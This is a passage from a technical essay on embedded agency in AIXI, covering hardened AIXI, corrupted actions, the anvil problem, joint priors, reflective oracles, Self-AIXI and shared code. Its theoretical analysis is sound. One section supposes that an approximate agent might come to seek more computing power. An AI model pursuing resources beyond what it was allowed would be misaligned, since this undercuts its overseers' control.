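The obvious extension of AIXI, called plain AIXI here, puts the executed actions into the history, updates on the percepts that followed, and keeps choosing the best action from there. Wyeth compares this agent to someone who watches a foolish friend play a video game badly and then takes over the controller. The friend's bad moves are no evidence that the controller is faulty.

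The alternative ignores the executed actions and recalculates what AIXI would have done. This requires a fixed way of breaking ties, so that AIXI's choice after any history is unique. Its first action $a^*_1$ then follows from the formula alone, its second from $a^*_1$ and the first percept, and so on:

$$a^*_t(e) \;=\; \pi^{\text{AIXI}}\bigl(a^*_{<t}(e),\,e_{<t}\bigr)$$

If $a'$ stands for the executed actions, the alternative agent follows the policy

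$$\pi^{\text{off}}(a'_{<t},\,e_{<t}) \;=\; \pi^{\text{AIXI}}\bigl(a^*_{<t}(e),\,e_{<t}\bigr)$$

The executed actions appear only on the left. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) calls this agent "hardened AIXI", after the radiation hardening of electronics, and credits Hutter as its co-inventor. The recalculation slows an approximation by a factor of about $t$ but makes AIXI no harder to approximate in principle.

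Suppose that moving right earns a reward of 1 and moving left earns 0, but a fault always swaps the two actions before the machine records them. Plain AIXI chooses right, moves left, and gets 0. Its history records that it moved left and got 0, which fits everything it believed, so it chooses right again and can keep failing forever. Hardened AIXI's history instead records that it chose right and got 0. After a few such results, it chooses left, the machine moves right, and the agent gets the reward.

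The result depends on where the fault lies. If the wires cross after the machine has recorded its action, plain AIXI also has "right" in its history and learns just as well. The anonymous AIXI researcher who saw little difference between silence and a constant "black" percept seems to have had this situation in mind. The researcher imagined that, after step 718, choosing one action has the effect of another. AIXI will think that it took the first action and will observe, perhaps, that the wrong arm stretches out. Any computable change to the actions therefore defines an environment already in AIXI's class. AIXI could not handle an uncomputable change, but neither could any computable agent. The researcher recommended thinking of AIXI as a policy chosen at the start and then followed, which is close to hardened AIXI. With recalculation, the researcher's claim is true wherever the fault lies.

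Wyeth tentatively thinks that people resemble hardened AIXI more than plain AIXI. We hear the words we say and see our hands close on a cup, but these are percepts. Any separate inner record of our decisions is hard to locate. Perhaps memory stores only what we observed ourselves doing, and we reconstruct our decisions afterwards. Wyeth calls the argument far from rigorous.

### Corruption as part of the environment

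Wyeth describes the tampering with a corruption function $f$. If the agent chooses $a_t$, then $f(a'_t \mid a'_{<t},a_t,e_{<t})$ is the probability that the machine executes $a'_t$. This probability can depend on what the machine has already done and on the percepts so far, so $f$ can describe a current that flows only when a warning light is on. Applying $f$ to a policy $\pi$ gives the corrupted policy

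$$(f\circ\pi)(a'_t \mid a'_{<t},e_{<t}) \;=\; \sum_{a_t} f(a'_t \mid a'_{<t},a_t,e_{<t})\;\pi(a_t \mid a'_{<t},e_{<t})$$

We can also count the corruption as part of the world. Let $\mu$ be the environment that receives the executed actions. The extended environment $\mu_f$ receives the chosen actions, corrupts them, and passes the results on to $\mu$:

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) \;=\; \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i},a_i,e_{<i})$$

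In the example with crossed wires, $\mu_f$ is simply a world in which the controls work backwards.

Wyeth's theorem says that the two descriptions give the same percepts the same probability. Write $\mu^{\pi}$ for the distribution over histories that results when policy $\pi$ acts in $\mu$. Then

$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu^{f\circ\pi^{\text{off}}}(a'_{1:t},\,e_{1:t}) \;=\; (\mu_f)^{\pi^{\text{AIXI}}}\bigl(a^*_{1:t}(e),\,e_{1:t}\bigr)$$

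On the left, hardened AIXI acts in the original world while something corrupts its actions. On the right, ordinary AIXI acts without interference in a world with the corruption built in.

The proof starts from the left side, where the probability of a history is the probability $\mu$ assigns to the percepts, multiplied at each step by the probability that the corrupted policy executes that step's action. The probability of executing an action is a sum over all the actions the agent might have chosen. Hardened AIXI's choice depends only on the percepts, so only the term for $a^*_i(e)$ is left. This gives $\mu$ multiplied by a product of $f$'s, and summing over all executed actions gives the definition of $\mu_f$ with $a^*(e)$ as the chosen actions. The last step fails for plain AIXI because its choice also depends on the executed actions. The theorem holds for any deterministic policy if we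 recalculate its actions in the same way.

Since rewards are part of the percepts, the two agents also have the same expected reward:

$$V_\mu^{\,f\circ\pi^{\text{off}}} \;=\; V_{\mu_f}^{\,\pi^{\text{AIXI}}}$$

The theorem shows that hardened AIXI does as well as AIXI would do in $\mu_f$. This is a little weaker than Wyeth's conclusion that hardened AIXI deals optimally with computable corruption, because AIXI has to learn that it is in $\mu_f$ and may stop exploring before it does. The theorem also covers only corruption of the actions. Both agents read their past percepts from an intact record, so the theorem doesn't cover tampering with the machine's memory of what it saw.

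A corollary covers an agent that can see itself in a mirror. Suppose every percept contains an image that shows unambiguously which action was just executed. Only one sequence of executed actions then fits any given percepts, so the sum on the left has a single term. Hardened AIXI discards the executed actions, but here it can recover them from its observations and compare them with what it would have chosen. Without a mirror, it has to infer the corruption from other effects, as it did from the missing reward when the wires were crossed.

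### Obedience, physics, and a mixture of the two

In Christiano's comparison, the model that puts A's outputs on the wire and the model that lets physics compute them never disagreed about a percept. Tampering makes them disagree. Suppose that hardened AIXI controls an arm that can move left or right, and watches it through a camera. At ten steps the machine runs normally and the arm makes the movement AIXI chose. At two steps in between, AIXI chooses right but a current drives the arm left. Three hypotheses share the same physics program:

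- Obedient arm: the arm does what AIXI chooses at every step.
- Physics only: the simulated machine moves the arm, and AIXI's choices have no effect.
- Combined: the arm does what AIXI chooses, except that physics takes over while the current flows.

Suppose "physics only" is the shortest hypothesis because it has no splice rule, "obedient arm" is 3 bits longer, and "combined" is 7 bits longer. These lengths are invented. A hypothesis that makes a definite prediction gives the predicted movement a probability of 99%. "Physics only" predicts that the current will drive the arm left, but it doesn't predict the results of the machine's calculations, so it gives each movement 50% at a normal step.

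| Posterior weight | Physics only | Obedient arm | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 88.3% | 11.0% | 0.7% |
| After 4 normal steps | 32.9% | 63.2% | 3.9% |
| After 2 steps with the current on | 89.3% | 0.02% | 10.7% |
| After 6 more normal steps | 12.1% | 0.1% | 87.7% |

Each step with the current on divides the weight of "obedient arm" by 99 relative to the other two. Each normal step roughly halves the weight of "physics only" relative to the two hypotheses that take AIXI's choices as input. "Combined" starts with far less weight, but it is the only hypothesis that predicts well at all twelve steps.

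Plain AIXI would learn nothing about corruption from the same experiment. Its history has "left" at the two steps where the arm went left, so "obedient arm" is right every time. The odds between that hypothesis and "combined" stay at 16 to 1 however often the engineers switch on the current.

Wyeth uses the normal steps to answer the worry that an agent which understands physics will come to see itself as a passive observer. Whenever the machine works, the recalculated choice $a^*$ predicts the executed action with certainty, while a physical simulation does so only if it can reproduce the machine's reasoning. What Wyeth calls the hypothesis of free will therefore gains weight relative to naturalism at the steps where the agent is in control, and loses weight at the others.

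How much "combined" gains on "physics only" depends on how well physics predicts the machine. If "physics only" also gave the right movement a probability of 99% at normal steps, it would always have 128 times the weight of "combined". Wyeth gives two reasons to expect physics to predict less well than this. In practice, a machine's choices are hard to compute from its physics, and in principle, no program in AIXI's class computes AIXI. Only the first reason applies to a real machine, and it weakens as the agent sees more of its own circuits.

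The predictions of "physics only" don't depend on the agent's actions, so the agent's choice in the example depends on the other two hypotheses. By the end, "combined" outweighs "obedient arm" by about 600 to 1. A large weight on "physics only" would matter only through Christiano's models with arbitrary triggers, which could inherit its advantage in weight.

The argument also assumes that the class contains a hypothesis that detects tampering and switches its method of prediction in response. Wyeth relies on a general expectation that any theory people can easily describe has a reasonable weight in the prior, and that AIXI will find it if it predicts well. This is plausible for "combined", which takes the choice $a^*$ as input and only needs to describe how the current affects it.

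### From a small current to an anvil

An agent that learns that a current moves the arm has not yet learned that an anvil would stop it, but Wyeth argues that the same physics covers both. If $\mu$ already contains the laws that govern the outside world, describing how those laws disturb the machine takes few additional bits. Observing interference therefore raises the weight of environments $\mu_f$ in which $\mu$ is the physics of the room and $f$ follows from the physics of the machine. In such an environment, crushing the processor causes permanent corruption, possibly with a reward of 0 from then on.

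A narrower hypothesis, with an exception for the current but none for anvils, could still fit the experiment's results. Varied tampering counts against such a hypothesis because each new exception makes it longer. Suppose that each exception takes 15 bits, and that engineers have tried a current, a magnet and a heat lamp. A program that lists the exceptions needs 45 bits for them. Another program could insert AIXI's choice deep inside the processor, at the register that holds the decision, and let physics carry it to the arm. If that takes 40 bits, this program is already shorter. Without extra bits, it also predicts that AIXI's choices will stop moving the arm once an anvil crushes the processor, because no circuit would then connect the register to the arm. Interference with the calculation itself, before any decision reaches the register, is harder to describe in this way. A program might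 contain only a statistical rule for it, such as that strong radiation makes the executed action random.

A statistical rule about how often tampering changes its actions can be enough for an agent to choose well. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* gives an example, suggested by Samuel Alexander, of a robot that cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its processor. Suppose finishing the job in one room is worth 10 and staying outside is worth 4, but radiation makes the robot ram a wall 70% of the time, for a reward of 0. Hardened AIXI learns that entering is worth 3 on average, so it stays out. Plain AIXI has a record of having steered into the wall, but each time it plans not to do so again, so it values the room at 10 and goes back in.

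Wyeth offers this as an improvement on an older example by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In Soares's "Heating Up" game, an agent may take one prize from a box, or crack the box by reversing a hash and take all ten. Cracking the box takes so much computation that the agent heats up, and a thermometer in the box then destroys the prizes. Soares argued that AIXI can't foresee this because it doesn't understand that it runs on hardware. Wyeth replies that an approximation of AIXI that controls its own computations will learn how they affect the room, including by heating it, just as it learns the effects of any other action. The case is harder if the heat makes the machine take actions it did not choose.

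The order of training matters for the anvil problem, so engineers should show the agent plenty of data about the outside world and tamper harmlessly with its hardware before they give it powerful actuators. In *Open Problems in AIXI Agent Foundations* (2024), Wyeth writes that the hardened version seems to solve the anvil problem in practice, though he says embedded versions of AIXI remain a subtle topic. He also accepts that plain AIXI may eventually destroy itself. Hutter's comparison with human dualists fits the hardened agent better, because someone who thinks that an immaterial soul moves the body through the nerves has reason to protect the nerves.

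### Pain, computing power and upgrades

One commenter objected that human dualists survived because injuries hurt, whatever they believed about the soul. The commenter added that early Christianity had to declare suicide a sin because dying soon after baptism looked like a quick way into heaven. Wyeth answered that engineers can lower AIXI's reward when its body is at risk, and that AIXI has no heaven to look forward to because it gets no reward after its percepts end. He was less sure that AIXI would expect its destruction to end its percepts, but thought it would under some conditions. He also addressed the worry that nobody could explain to AIXI what its body is, replying that nobody has to because sensors can send a pain signal long before the agent understands what the signal means.

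Another commenter pressed the point by citing people born unable to feel pain. They have ordinary human intelligence, yet they blind themselves, jump off roofs to impress their friends, or walk on an injured foot until it turns septic. These cases are good evidence that Hutter's analogy doesn't prove a learner needs no built-in protection, though they don't affect the theorem. Wyeth agrees that a pain signal seems wise. Without one, engineers would have to keep the agent from harming itself until it knew enough to protect its hardware. He still expects a sufficiently capable agent that had gone through the tampering to look after itself without pain.

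Wyeth himself identified a problem with approximations. A real machine can only estimate $a^*$, and its estimate improves with computing power. Suppose the machine chose left at step 1,000, but by step 2,000 it has a faster processor and calculates that it should have chosen right. The old action now looks like corruption, so the agent might conclude that more computing power reduces corruption and start seeking more computing power. Wyeth could not prove that this happens, because the estimates may not converge smoothly.

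Lasting damage seems to cause the opposite error. A machine that has lost half its memory recalculates its history with the remaining half. If it now computes less well, some of its best past choices will look corrupted. The definition avoids this error only by assuming that the recalculation is always correct, which may not be true for a damaged machine.

A further commenter thought that an approximation could easily foresee the effects of losing capacity but not those of a large gain. It might extrapolate from past improvements, but it could not predict how much better things would go if it became ten times smarter and the smarter version then repeated this several times. Wyeth conceded that increases in intelligence may be harder to understand than decreases, and left open whether hardened AIXI can pursue computing power deliberately. The anonymous researcher remarked that the ideal AIXI's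 chip needs no upgrade because it already computes the uncomputable, and that AIXI could still find out how to improve the rest of the robot.

### Corrupted actions and physical choices

Hardened AIXI learns from this that physical events can come between its choices and its movements, but not that choosing is itself a physical event. Its hypotheses all take $a^*$ as given, so no percept can count for or against any explanation of where it comes from. A person can recognise afterwards that a drug impaired their judgement, but hardened AIXI, after similar interference, can conclude only that something moved its arm.

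The theorem implies that the ideal agent handles computable corruption just as well without this belief, though its absence may hurt the agent elsewhere. Wyeth says that hardened AIXI can learn about its embeddedness only from interference with its performance, and perhaps never from the fact that the world contains computers. He adds that it seems unable to reason about which of several observers it might be, but he is unsure whether this matters in practice. Meulemans and colleagues study agents whose hypotheses predict the agent's own actions as well as its percepts, so evidence about its hardware can also change what the agent expects itself to choose.

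## One prior over the agent's actions and its percepts

AIXI's hypotheses don't have to explain the agent's choices. Wyeth and Hutter changed this by applying Solomonoff's prior to the whole history, including the agent's actions. This is the most direct way to embed AIXI in its world, and they write that others had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

A hypothesis in this joint prior is a program $\lambda$ that produces actions and percepts in turn. Meulemans and colleagues call it a universe, because it describes the agent and its surroundings together. The joint prior is

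$$\xi_U(a_1e_1\dots a_te_t) \;=\; \sum_{\lambda} 2^{-K(\lambda)}\,\lambda(a_1e_1\dots a_te_t)$$

The double bar is gone because no part of the history is given. A universe that assigns probability one half to the agent's action loses one bit of weight, as it would for a percept.

### What it costs to explain the agent's choices

To turn an environment into a universe, we add a source for the actions. Suppose the agent is a real, deterministic machine that chooses between two actions at each step, and its software takes 5,000 bits to describe on its own. Environment P, which splices the agent's actions into a simulated world, can get those actions from a fair coin or by running the software as a separate program. Environment R, whose physics already computes the agent's signals, needs only a rule that prints the signal at the output port as the action. In the table, we assume 20 bits for that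 rule and take the other lengths from the earlier comparison of P and R.

| Universe | Program length | Weight lost on actions in 10,000 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, with a fair coin as the chooser | 600 bits | 10,000 bits | 10,600 bits |
| P, with the agent's software as a separate program | 5,600 bits | none | 5,600 bits |
| R, with a rule that reads the output port | 580 bits | none | 580 bits |

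Under AIXI's own prior, the soul in P added only the 40 bits of the splice rule to the description length. Under the joint prior, that length also includes a full description of the chooser, so Tim Freeman's argument about encoding the agent's outputs in fewer bits works here.

The last two programs print exactly the same history, so observation can't reduce the physical one's lead of 5,020 bits.

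The comparison gives much the same result for an ideal agent, although no program computes its choices. A simulated machine that matches 999 in 1,000 of those choices loses about 114 bits over 10,000 steps, while the coin loses 10,000 bits.

### Dualism as a special case

Wyeth and Hutter also define the joint prior of a convinced dualist. This dualistic mixture draws the agent's policy $\pi$ and the environment $\nu$ independently, each with a weight set by its own length. The sum over all pairs splits into two factors:

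$$\xi_{\text{dual}} \;=\; \Bigl(\sum_{\pi} 2^{-K(\pi)}\,\pi(a_{1:t}\,\|\,e_{<t})\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\Bigr)$$

The second factor is AIXI's mixture $\xi$. When we ask what percepts to expect given the actions, the first factor cancels. AIXI therefore has the beliefs of a joint reasoner who is certain that the chooser and the world are independent.

The dualistic mixture is a lower semicomputable distribution over histories, so it is one of the hypotheses in the joint prior. This means that $\xi_U$ dominates $\xi_{\text{dual}}$, i.e. $\xi_U \ge c\,\xi_{\text{dual}}$ for every history, where $c$ is a fixed positive number. If the dualistic mixture takes 50 bits to specify, $c$ is about $2^{-50}$. The total log loss of a reasoner with the joint prior is then at most about 50 bits more than that of a reasoner who assumed dualism from the start, however long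 the history. The joint prior can therefore accommodate dualism if the evidence supports it.

### Choosing when the choice is evidence

Joint AIXI takes the actions with the highest expected reward under the joint prior's predictions. To work out what would follow a possible action $a$ after a history $h$, it first updates on $a$ as if it had observed it:

$$w(\lambda \mid h\,a) \;=\; \frac{2^{-K(\lambda)}\,\lambda(h\,a)}{\xi_U(h\,a)}$$

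This is a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news. AIXI's own rule is closer to causal decision theory, which treats an action as an intervention from outside, not as evidence about the rest of the world.

The difference matters for hypotheses like Christiano's Model 2, which can't influence AIXI's choices. Suppose joint AIXI gives equal weight to two universes, and physics computes the agent's actions in both. In the first, the machine's software makes it repair a broken pump, and the total reward is 60. In the second, the software makes it leave the pump alone, and the total is 40. Updating on either action eliminates the universe where the machine does the other, so repairing the pump is worth 60 and leaving it alone is worth 40. The agent repairs the pump even though it is certain that physics determines what it does. Meulemans and colleagues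 describe such agents as behaving as though their choice determined which universe they inhabit.

Updating on an action causes trouble when the agent is almost sure that it won't take that action. Suppose ordinary universes have nearly all the weight and give an odd string of outputs a probability of $10^{-12}$. Another universe has a billionth of the weight, but in it the agent is sure to send the string and never receives a reward again. When joint AIXI considers sending the string, this universe's share rises to 99.9%, and the agent expects disaster from a harmless output. If a great reward followed the string in that universe instead, the agent would send it.

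Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and any environment, there are joint beliefs under which that policy is the agent's best response, because any departure from it is evidence of a low-reward universe. Unlike the dogmatic prior for ordinary AIXI, which required an environment that punished departures, these beliefs don't require a departure to cause anything bad.

Wyeth and Hutter mention a compromise. We can split each universe into a policy and an environment, discard the policy, give the environment the universe's original weight, and update on percepts alone. The resulting mixture includes both AIXI's mixture and the joint prior's predictor among its terms, so it dominates both. It gives some weight to evidential reasoning, but each hypothesis gains or loses weight only according to how well it predicts the percepts given the actions.

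### An echo the joint prior may never learn

The joint prior can fail even in an echo environment where the agent sends 0 or 1 and its only percept is a reward equal to what it sent. Wyeth and Hutter use a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to show that, for some sequences of actions, the probability the joint prior gives to the correct reward does not converge to 1.

If that level is 0.9, the probability of the whole sequence of rewards falls below about 1 in 38,000 after a hundred of these steps, and keeps falling towards zero. AIXI's mixture contains the echo as a short program. If that program takes 15 bits, the mixture never gives the rewards a probability below $2^{-15}$, or about 1 in 33,000. The joint prior's predictions for percepts therefore don't dominate AIXI's.

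This is consistent with the result that the joint prior dominates the dualistic mixture, because that result concerns the probability of the actions multiplied by the probability of the rewards. If the joint prior's probability for the rewards keeps shrinking relative to the mixture's, its probability for the actions must keep growing relative to the mixture's.

Solomonoff's normalisation removes the failure. The 2011 paper proves that the normalised prior learns to predict any symbols that a fixed program computes from the preceding ones, even if an adversary chooses all the other symbols. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the normalised prior learns every deterministic environment in AIXI's class as long as percepts keep arriving. They doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

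Together, the two theorems explain the failure in the echo environment. After normalisation, the probability of the correct reward approaches 1, so the wrong reward's share must vanish. The probability that the unnormalised prior withholds from the correct reward must therefore be missing probability. If missing probability is interpreted as the probability of death, joint AIXI learns the echo but, at infinitely many steps, assigns a substantial probability to dying. Normalisation removes that probability of death, but it also brings back the anvil problem.

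### What the adversary leaves open

These theorems let an adversary choose the actions, because joint AIXI's choices don't come from any hypothesis in its class and Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to prove anything useful about them. Joint AIXI might never produce any of the harmful sequences. In the echo environment, for example, the best plan is to send 1 forever, and the joint prior would soon learn to predict this history because it is computable. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments. They conjecture that AIXI's mixture fails to dominate the joint prior's predictions, since letting actions count as evidence should sometimes improve a forecast.

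The harmful sequences are all uncomputable. If a real machine follows a computable policy in a computable world, some program generates its whole history, so the joint prior contains the true universe and Solomonoff's bound limits the total error in predicting both actions and percepts. The negative theorem therefore doesn't affect the ideal prior's predictions of such a robot's history, but it does affect an ideal agent that reasons about itself, because joint AIXI is uncomputable and so, like AIXI, is outside its own hypothesis class.

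### Putting the agent in its own class

Joint AIXI violates the grain of truth condition, which requires the true process to be among the hypotheses, with non-zero prior weight. If the condition holds, Bayesian predictions converge to the true probabilities almost surely. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced it in 1993 for players who learn to predict one another in a repeated game. In that setting, each player's hypotheses must include the best strategies of other players who are reasoning about that player.

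Small classes can satisfy this condition. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) retell Kalai and Lehrer's example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until some chosen round or until anyone defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the opponent uses, some strategy in the class is a best reply.

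When a large class is missing an agent's best policy, adding that policy starts a loop, which Meulemans and colleagues describe for two players. Adding the first player's best policy to the second player's class changes the second player's predictions, and so may change the second player's best policy to one missing from the first player's class. Adding that policy to the first player's class changes the first player's best policy again. To stop the loop, we need a class that already contains the best policies of agents who use that class as their hypotheses.

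### Reflective oracles

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to build such classes. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions for a computer program, including questions no program can settle. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs a given symbol with probability greater than some number $p$. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

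The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be false. If the oracle tosses a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random.

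A program with such an oracle can estimate the consequences of each action by asking repeated questions, even when the world contains other agents doing the same. Taylor, Fallenstein and Jan Leike used this in 2016 to give the first rich class with a grain of truth. Their class contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. Wyeth and colleagues correct and extend the 2016 proofs. Meulemans and colleagues extend the construction to universes. If an agent with a joint prior and unlimited planning acts in an environment that an oracle program can run, the resulting universe is among the agent's own hypotheses, so the agent's actions are no longer adversarial relative to the prior.

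Reflective oracles change what a silent program predicts, because they must divide all the probability among the possible symbols. If a program is certain to print nothing, the oracle may divide the probability in any way. For example, the read-out rule that waits for the processor to read its input register prints nothing after an anvil has crushed the processor. One reflective oracle may then complete the rule's output with the highest reward forever, and another with no reward. Two agents with the same physics, read-out rules and prior but different oracles could therefore disagree about whether to drop the anvil.

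Wyeth and colleagues also show that every probability distribution over sequences is computable relative to some reflective oracle. None of these oracles is the canonical choice. Agents that predict one another must all use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people. The assumption is more reasonable for a single agent that predicts itself.

### Self-AIXI

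Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in 2023. It predicts its own future actions with a mixture of policies $\zeta$ and the percepts with a separate mixture of environments $\xi$. AIXI searches over every possible plan, but Self-AIXI chooses only its present action:

$$a_t \;\in\; \arg\max_{a}\; V_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h\,a)$$

The value on the right is the expected reward if the agent takes $a$ now and then acts as $\zeta$ predicts. As the agent makes better choices, they enter its record, and $\zeta$ comes to predict more of them. Catt and colleagues needed the class of policies to include Self-AIXI's own, but they did not construct such a class. Wyeth and colleagues constructed one by giving the policies and environments the same reflective oracle.

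Self-AIXI models itself but is still dualistic because, like the dualistic mixture, it updates its beliefs about policies only on actions and its beliefs about environments only on percepts. Seeing a diagram of its own circuits does not immediately change the weights it gives to policies. A policy program can take the diagram as input and use it to predict the agent's choices, but the program gains weight only when the agent makes those choices. Under the joint prior, seeing the diagram can itself raise the weight of a universe whose physics predicts both the diagram and the agent's next action.

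A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good choices either. Meulemans and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI can fail to converge to AIXI's best plan if the reference machine is unfavourable, even though its class contains the truth. The same is true of any agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead and relies on its self-model for the rest. Their counterexample again uses dogmatic beliefs.

### The reflective universal inductor

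Meulemans and colleagues also built a different oracle, which answers questions about the agent's predictions. Each question is whether the universal predictor, given a particular history, assigns a particular next bit a probability above some number $p$. The universal predictor is a mixture over all programs of a certain kind that can consult this oracle, so the mixture and the oracle's answers depend on each other. The paper proves that a consistent solution exists for every lower semicomputable universal prior, though it may not be unique, and calls the resulting predictor a reflective universal inductor.

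A program can estimate a probability by querying whether it is above one half, then whether it is above one quarter or three quarters, and so on. Ten queries locate it to within about one part in a thousand. An exact value could take infinitely many queries, but the existence proof requires every program to have a limit on how many it makes before printing each bit. An agent in this class must therefore plan a finite number of steps ahead and accept some error. Over time, its planning horizon can grow without limit and its error can shrink to zero.

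If one or more of these agents act in an environment that the same kind of program can run, the combined universe is in the class. The inductor therefore has a grain of truth, and its predictions of the percepts and of the agent's own actions converge to the true probabilities. Because the inductor's predictions are already consistent with every agent's use of them, an agent doesn't have to simulate itself predicting itself without end, which one of Christiano's commenters feared it would.

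Reflective oracles allow unlimited planning and let agents with different priors share one oracle, but they complete silent programs arbitrarily. The inductor builds one prior into the oracle and rules out exact planning over an unlimited horizon, but it leaves the probability of silence unassigned, as Solomonoff's prior does. Meulemans and colleagues suggest assigning that probability to a special symbol meaning that the universe, including the agent, has ceased to exist. The inductor therefore seems better suited to questions about anvils, since its predictions about what follows the impact don't depend on how an oracle completes silent programs.

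### Shared code

A joint prior can also represent a connection between the agent and the world that the dualistic mixture excludes. If the agent and its surroundings have code in common, one program can contain that code once and use it for both. Meulemans and colleagues measure the effect by comparing the prior weight of a universe with the product of the weights of its policy and environment. The logarithm of this ratio, their "degree of structural similarity", is roughly

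$$S \;\approx\; K(\pi) + K(\nu) - K(\lambda)$$

apart from a constant. The table gives invented lengths for three cases.

| Case | Policy alone | Environment alone | Both, described separately | One joint program | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A physical world whose laws and initial conditions produce the agent | 590 bits | 600 bits | 1,190 bits | 580 bits | 610 bits |
| A simple room and an agent with unrelated software | 5,000 bits | 200 bits | 5,200 bits | 5,220 bits | −20 bits |
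| The same room with a second machine running the agent's software | 5,000 bits | 5,200 bits | 10,200 bits | 5,240 bits | 4,960 bits |

In the first row, the shortest separate description of the agent is another simulation of the same physics, plus 90 bits to locate the agent's computer and feed it the percepts. This avoids writing out the 5,000 bits of software, but it means the dualistic mixture counts the 500 bits of physics twice. The joint program counts them once and doesn't have to override the simulated signals, so its weight is $2^{610}$ times greater.

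The second row shows that under the joint prior, a description is at most slightly longer than the separate policy and environment descriptions combined, because a short routine that passes actions and percepts can connect any policy program to any environment program. But the joint description can be shorter by any amount.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that the saving has no upper limit. For every reference machine and every way of encoding programs, there are policies and environments whose degree of similarity exceeds any number we choose. A simplicity prior over universes is therefore never a product of independent priors over agents and environments, even approximately. Their proof uses a contrived family of universes in which the policy and the environment both use the same function. Making the function more complicated increases the saving without limit. A further theorem extends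 this to any infinite family in which agents and environments share subroutines, provided that we can recover the subroutines from the behaviour of either one.

Shared code helps materialism only if the shared code is physics. In the third row, the two machines could be two souls with the same character, both outside the physical world, and the joint program would save just as much. The theorem also doesn't imply that a particular agent shares much with its surroundings. The agent with a local model in the second row shares no code with the room, and its joint prior slightly favours the separate description. So the argument for an embodied hypothesis depends, as in Christiano's comparison, on whether the shortest account of the percepts already contains the agent.

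### How shared code affects predictions and choices

In the third row of the table, Solomonoff's bound on the total expected error is about 5,240 bits under the joint prior and 10,200 under the dualistic one. These are only upper limits, and Meulemans and colleagues give examples in which a strongly coupled prior makes the same predictions as its decoupled counterpart. They also prove that the joint prior does at least as well on average if we weight the possible universes by that prior.

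Suppose the two machines in the third row play one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. AIXI treats the other machine's move as independent of its own, so it always gains 1 by defecting. An agent with the joint prior can treat its own move as evidence about the other's. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.8 to the other machine running the same software and therefore making the same move. If the software differs, the other machine is equally likely to cooperate or defect. The expected payoff is then $0.8\times 2 + 0.2\times 1 = 1.8$ for cooperating and $0.8\times 1 + 0.2\times 2 = 1.2$ for defecting. The agent cooperates, as it would if the probability of shared software were anything above one half.

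The joint prior therefore gives the agent something close to the indexical belief that AIXI lacks. If a universe uses the same code for a machine in the room and for the agent's own actions, the agent can infer from its choice what the machine will do, even though it has no hypothesis labelled "I am that object". The commenter who proposed the program B to Christiano wanted a similar result, but with the joint prior the agent only has to discard the universes that conflict with its chosen action.

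### A policy that the world can change

Meulemans and colleagues state that their requirements for an embedded agent do not cover an agent whose policy the environment modifies. In their theorems, the true universe combines an environment with a policy that stays the same throughout, so damage to the hardware never changes how the agent chooses. The hypothesis class does include universes in which damage changes the agent's later actions, but how much the agent takes them into account depends on how it plans.

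Suppose an agent has 100 steps left and normally earns 0.5 at each. If it knocks a cup of coffee into its computer, it earns 1 immediately, but the agent is nearly certain that it would then act at random and earn 0.1 per step. An agent that chooses only its present action and relies on its self-model for the rest values the spill at $1 + 99\times 0.1 = 10.9$. Leaving the cup alone is worth 50, so it does that. An agent that plans every step assumes it will take the best available actions later, whatever its self-model predicts. It values the spill at $1 + 99\times 0.5 = 50.5$ and knocks the cup over.

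The joint prior can even make the planning agent more confident that the spill is harmless, because the agent treats the actions in a plan as evidence when it evaluates that plan. A damaged machine that acts at random picks the better of two actions only half the time, so a plan with 20 good actions after the spill shifts the odds by about a million to one in favour of the coffee having done no damage. Relying on the self-model avoids this mistake, but an agent that always relies on it after a fixed number of steps may never converge to the best plan.

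Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, but they note that this version has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat a chance to make itself more intelligent.

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest in 2012 with their theory of space-time embedded intelligence. In their most extreme model, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. It has no protected policy, so spilled coffee rewrites some of those bits, and the agent's later behaviour follows from whatever remains. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little about the agent.

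## The world as it appears against a simulation of it

Orseau and Ring's agent consists of bits on the tape of the machine that computes its universe, so a program that predicts what the agent sees has to find those bits as well as run the universe. The read-out rule in environments P and R did this, but its length of 60 bits was invented. The real length depends on the world and can determine which world AIXI believes it is in.

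### Scoring a theory together with its observer

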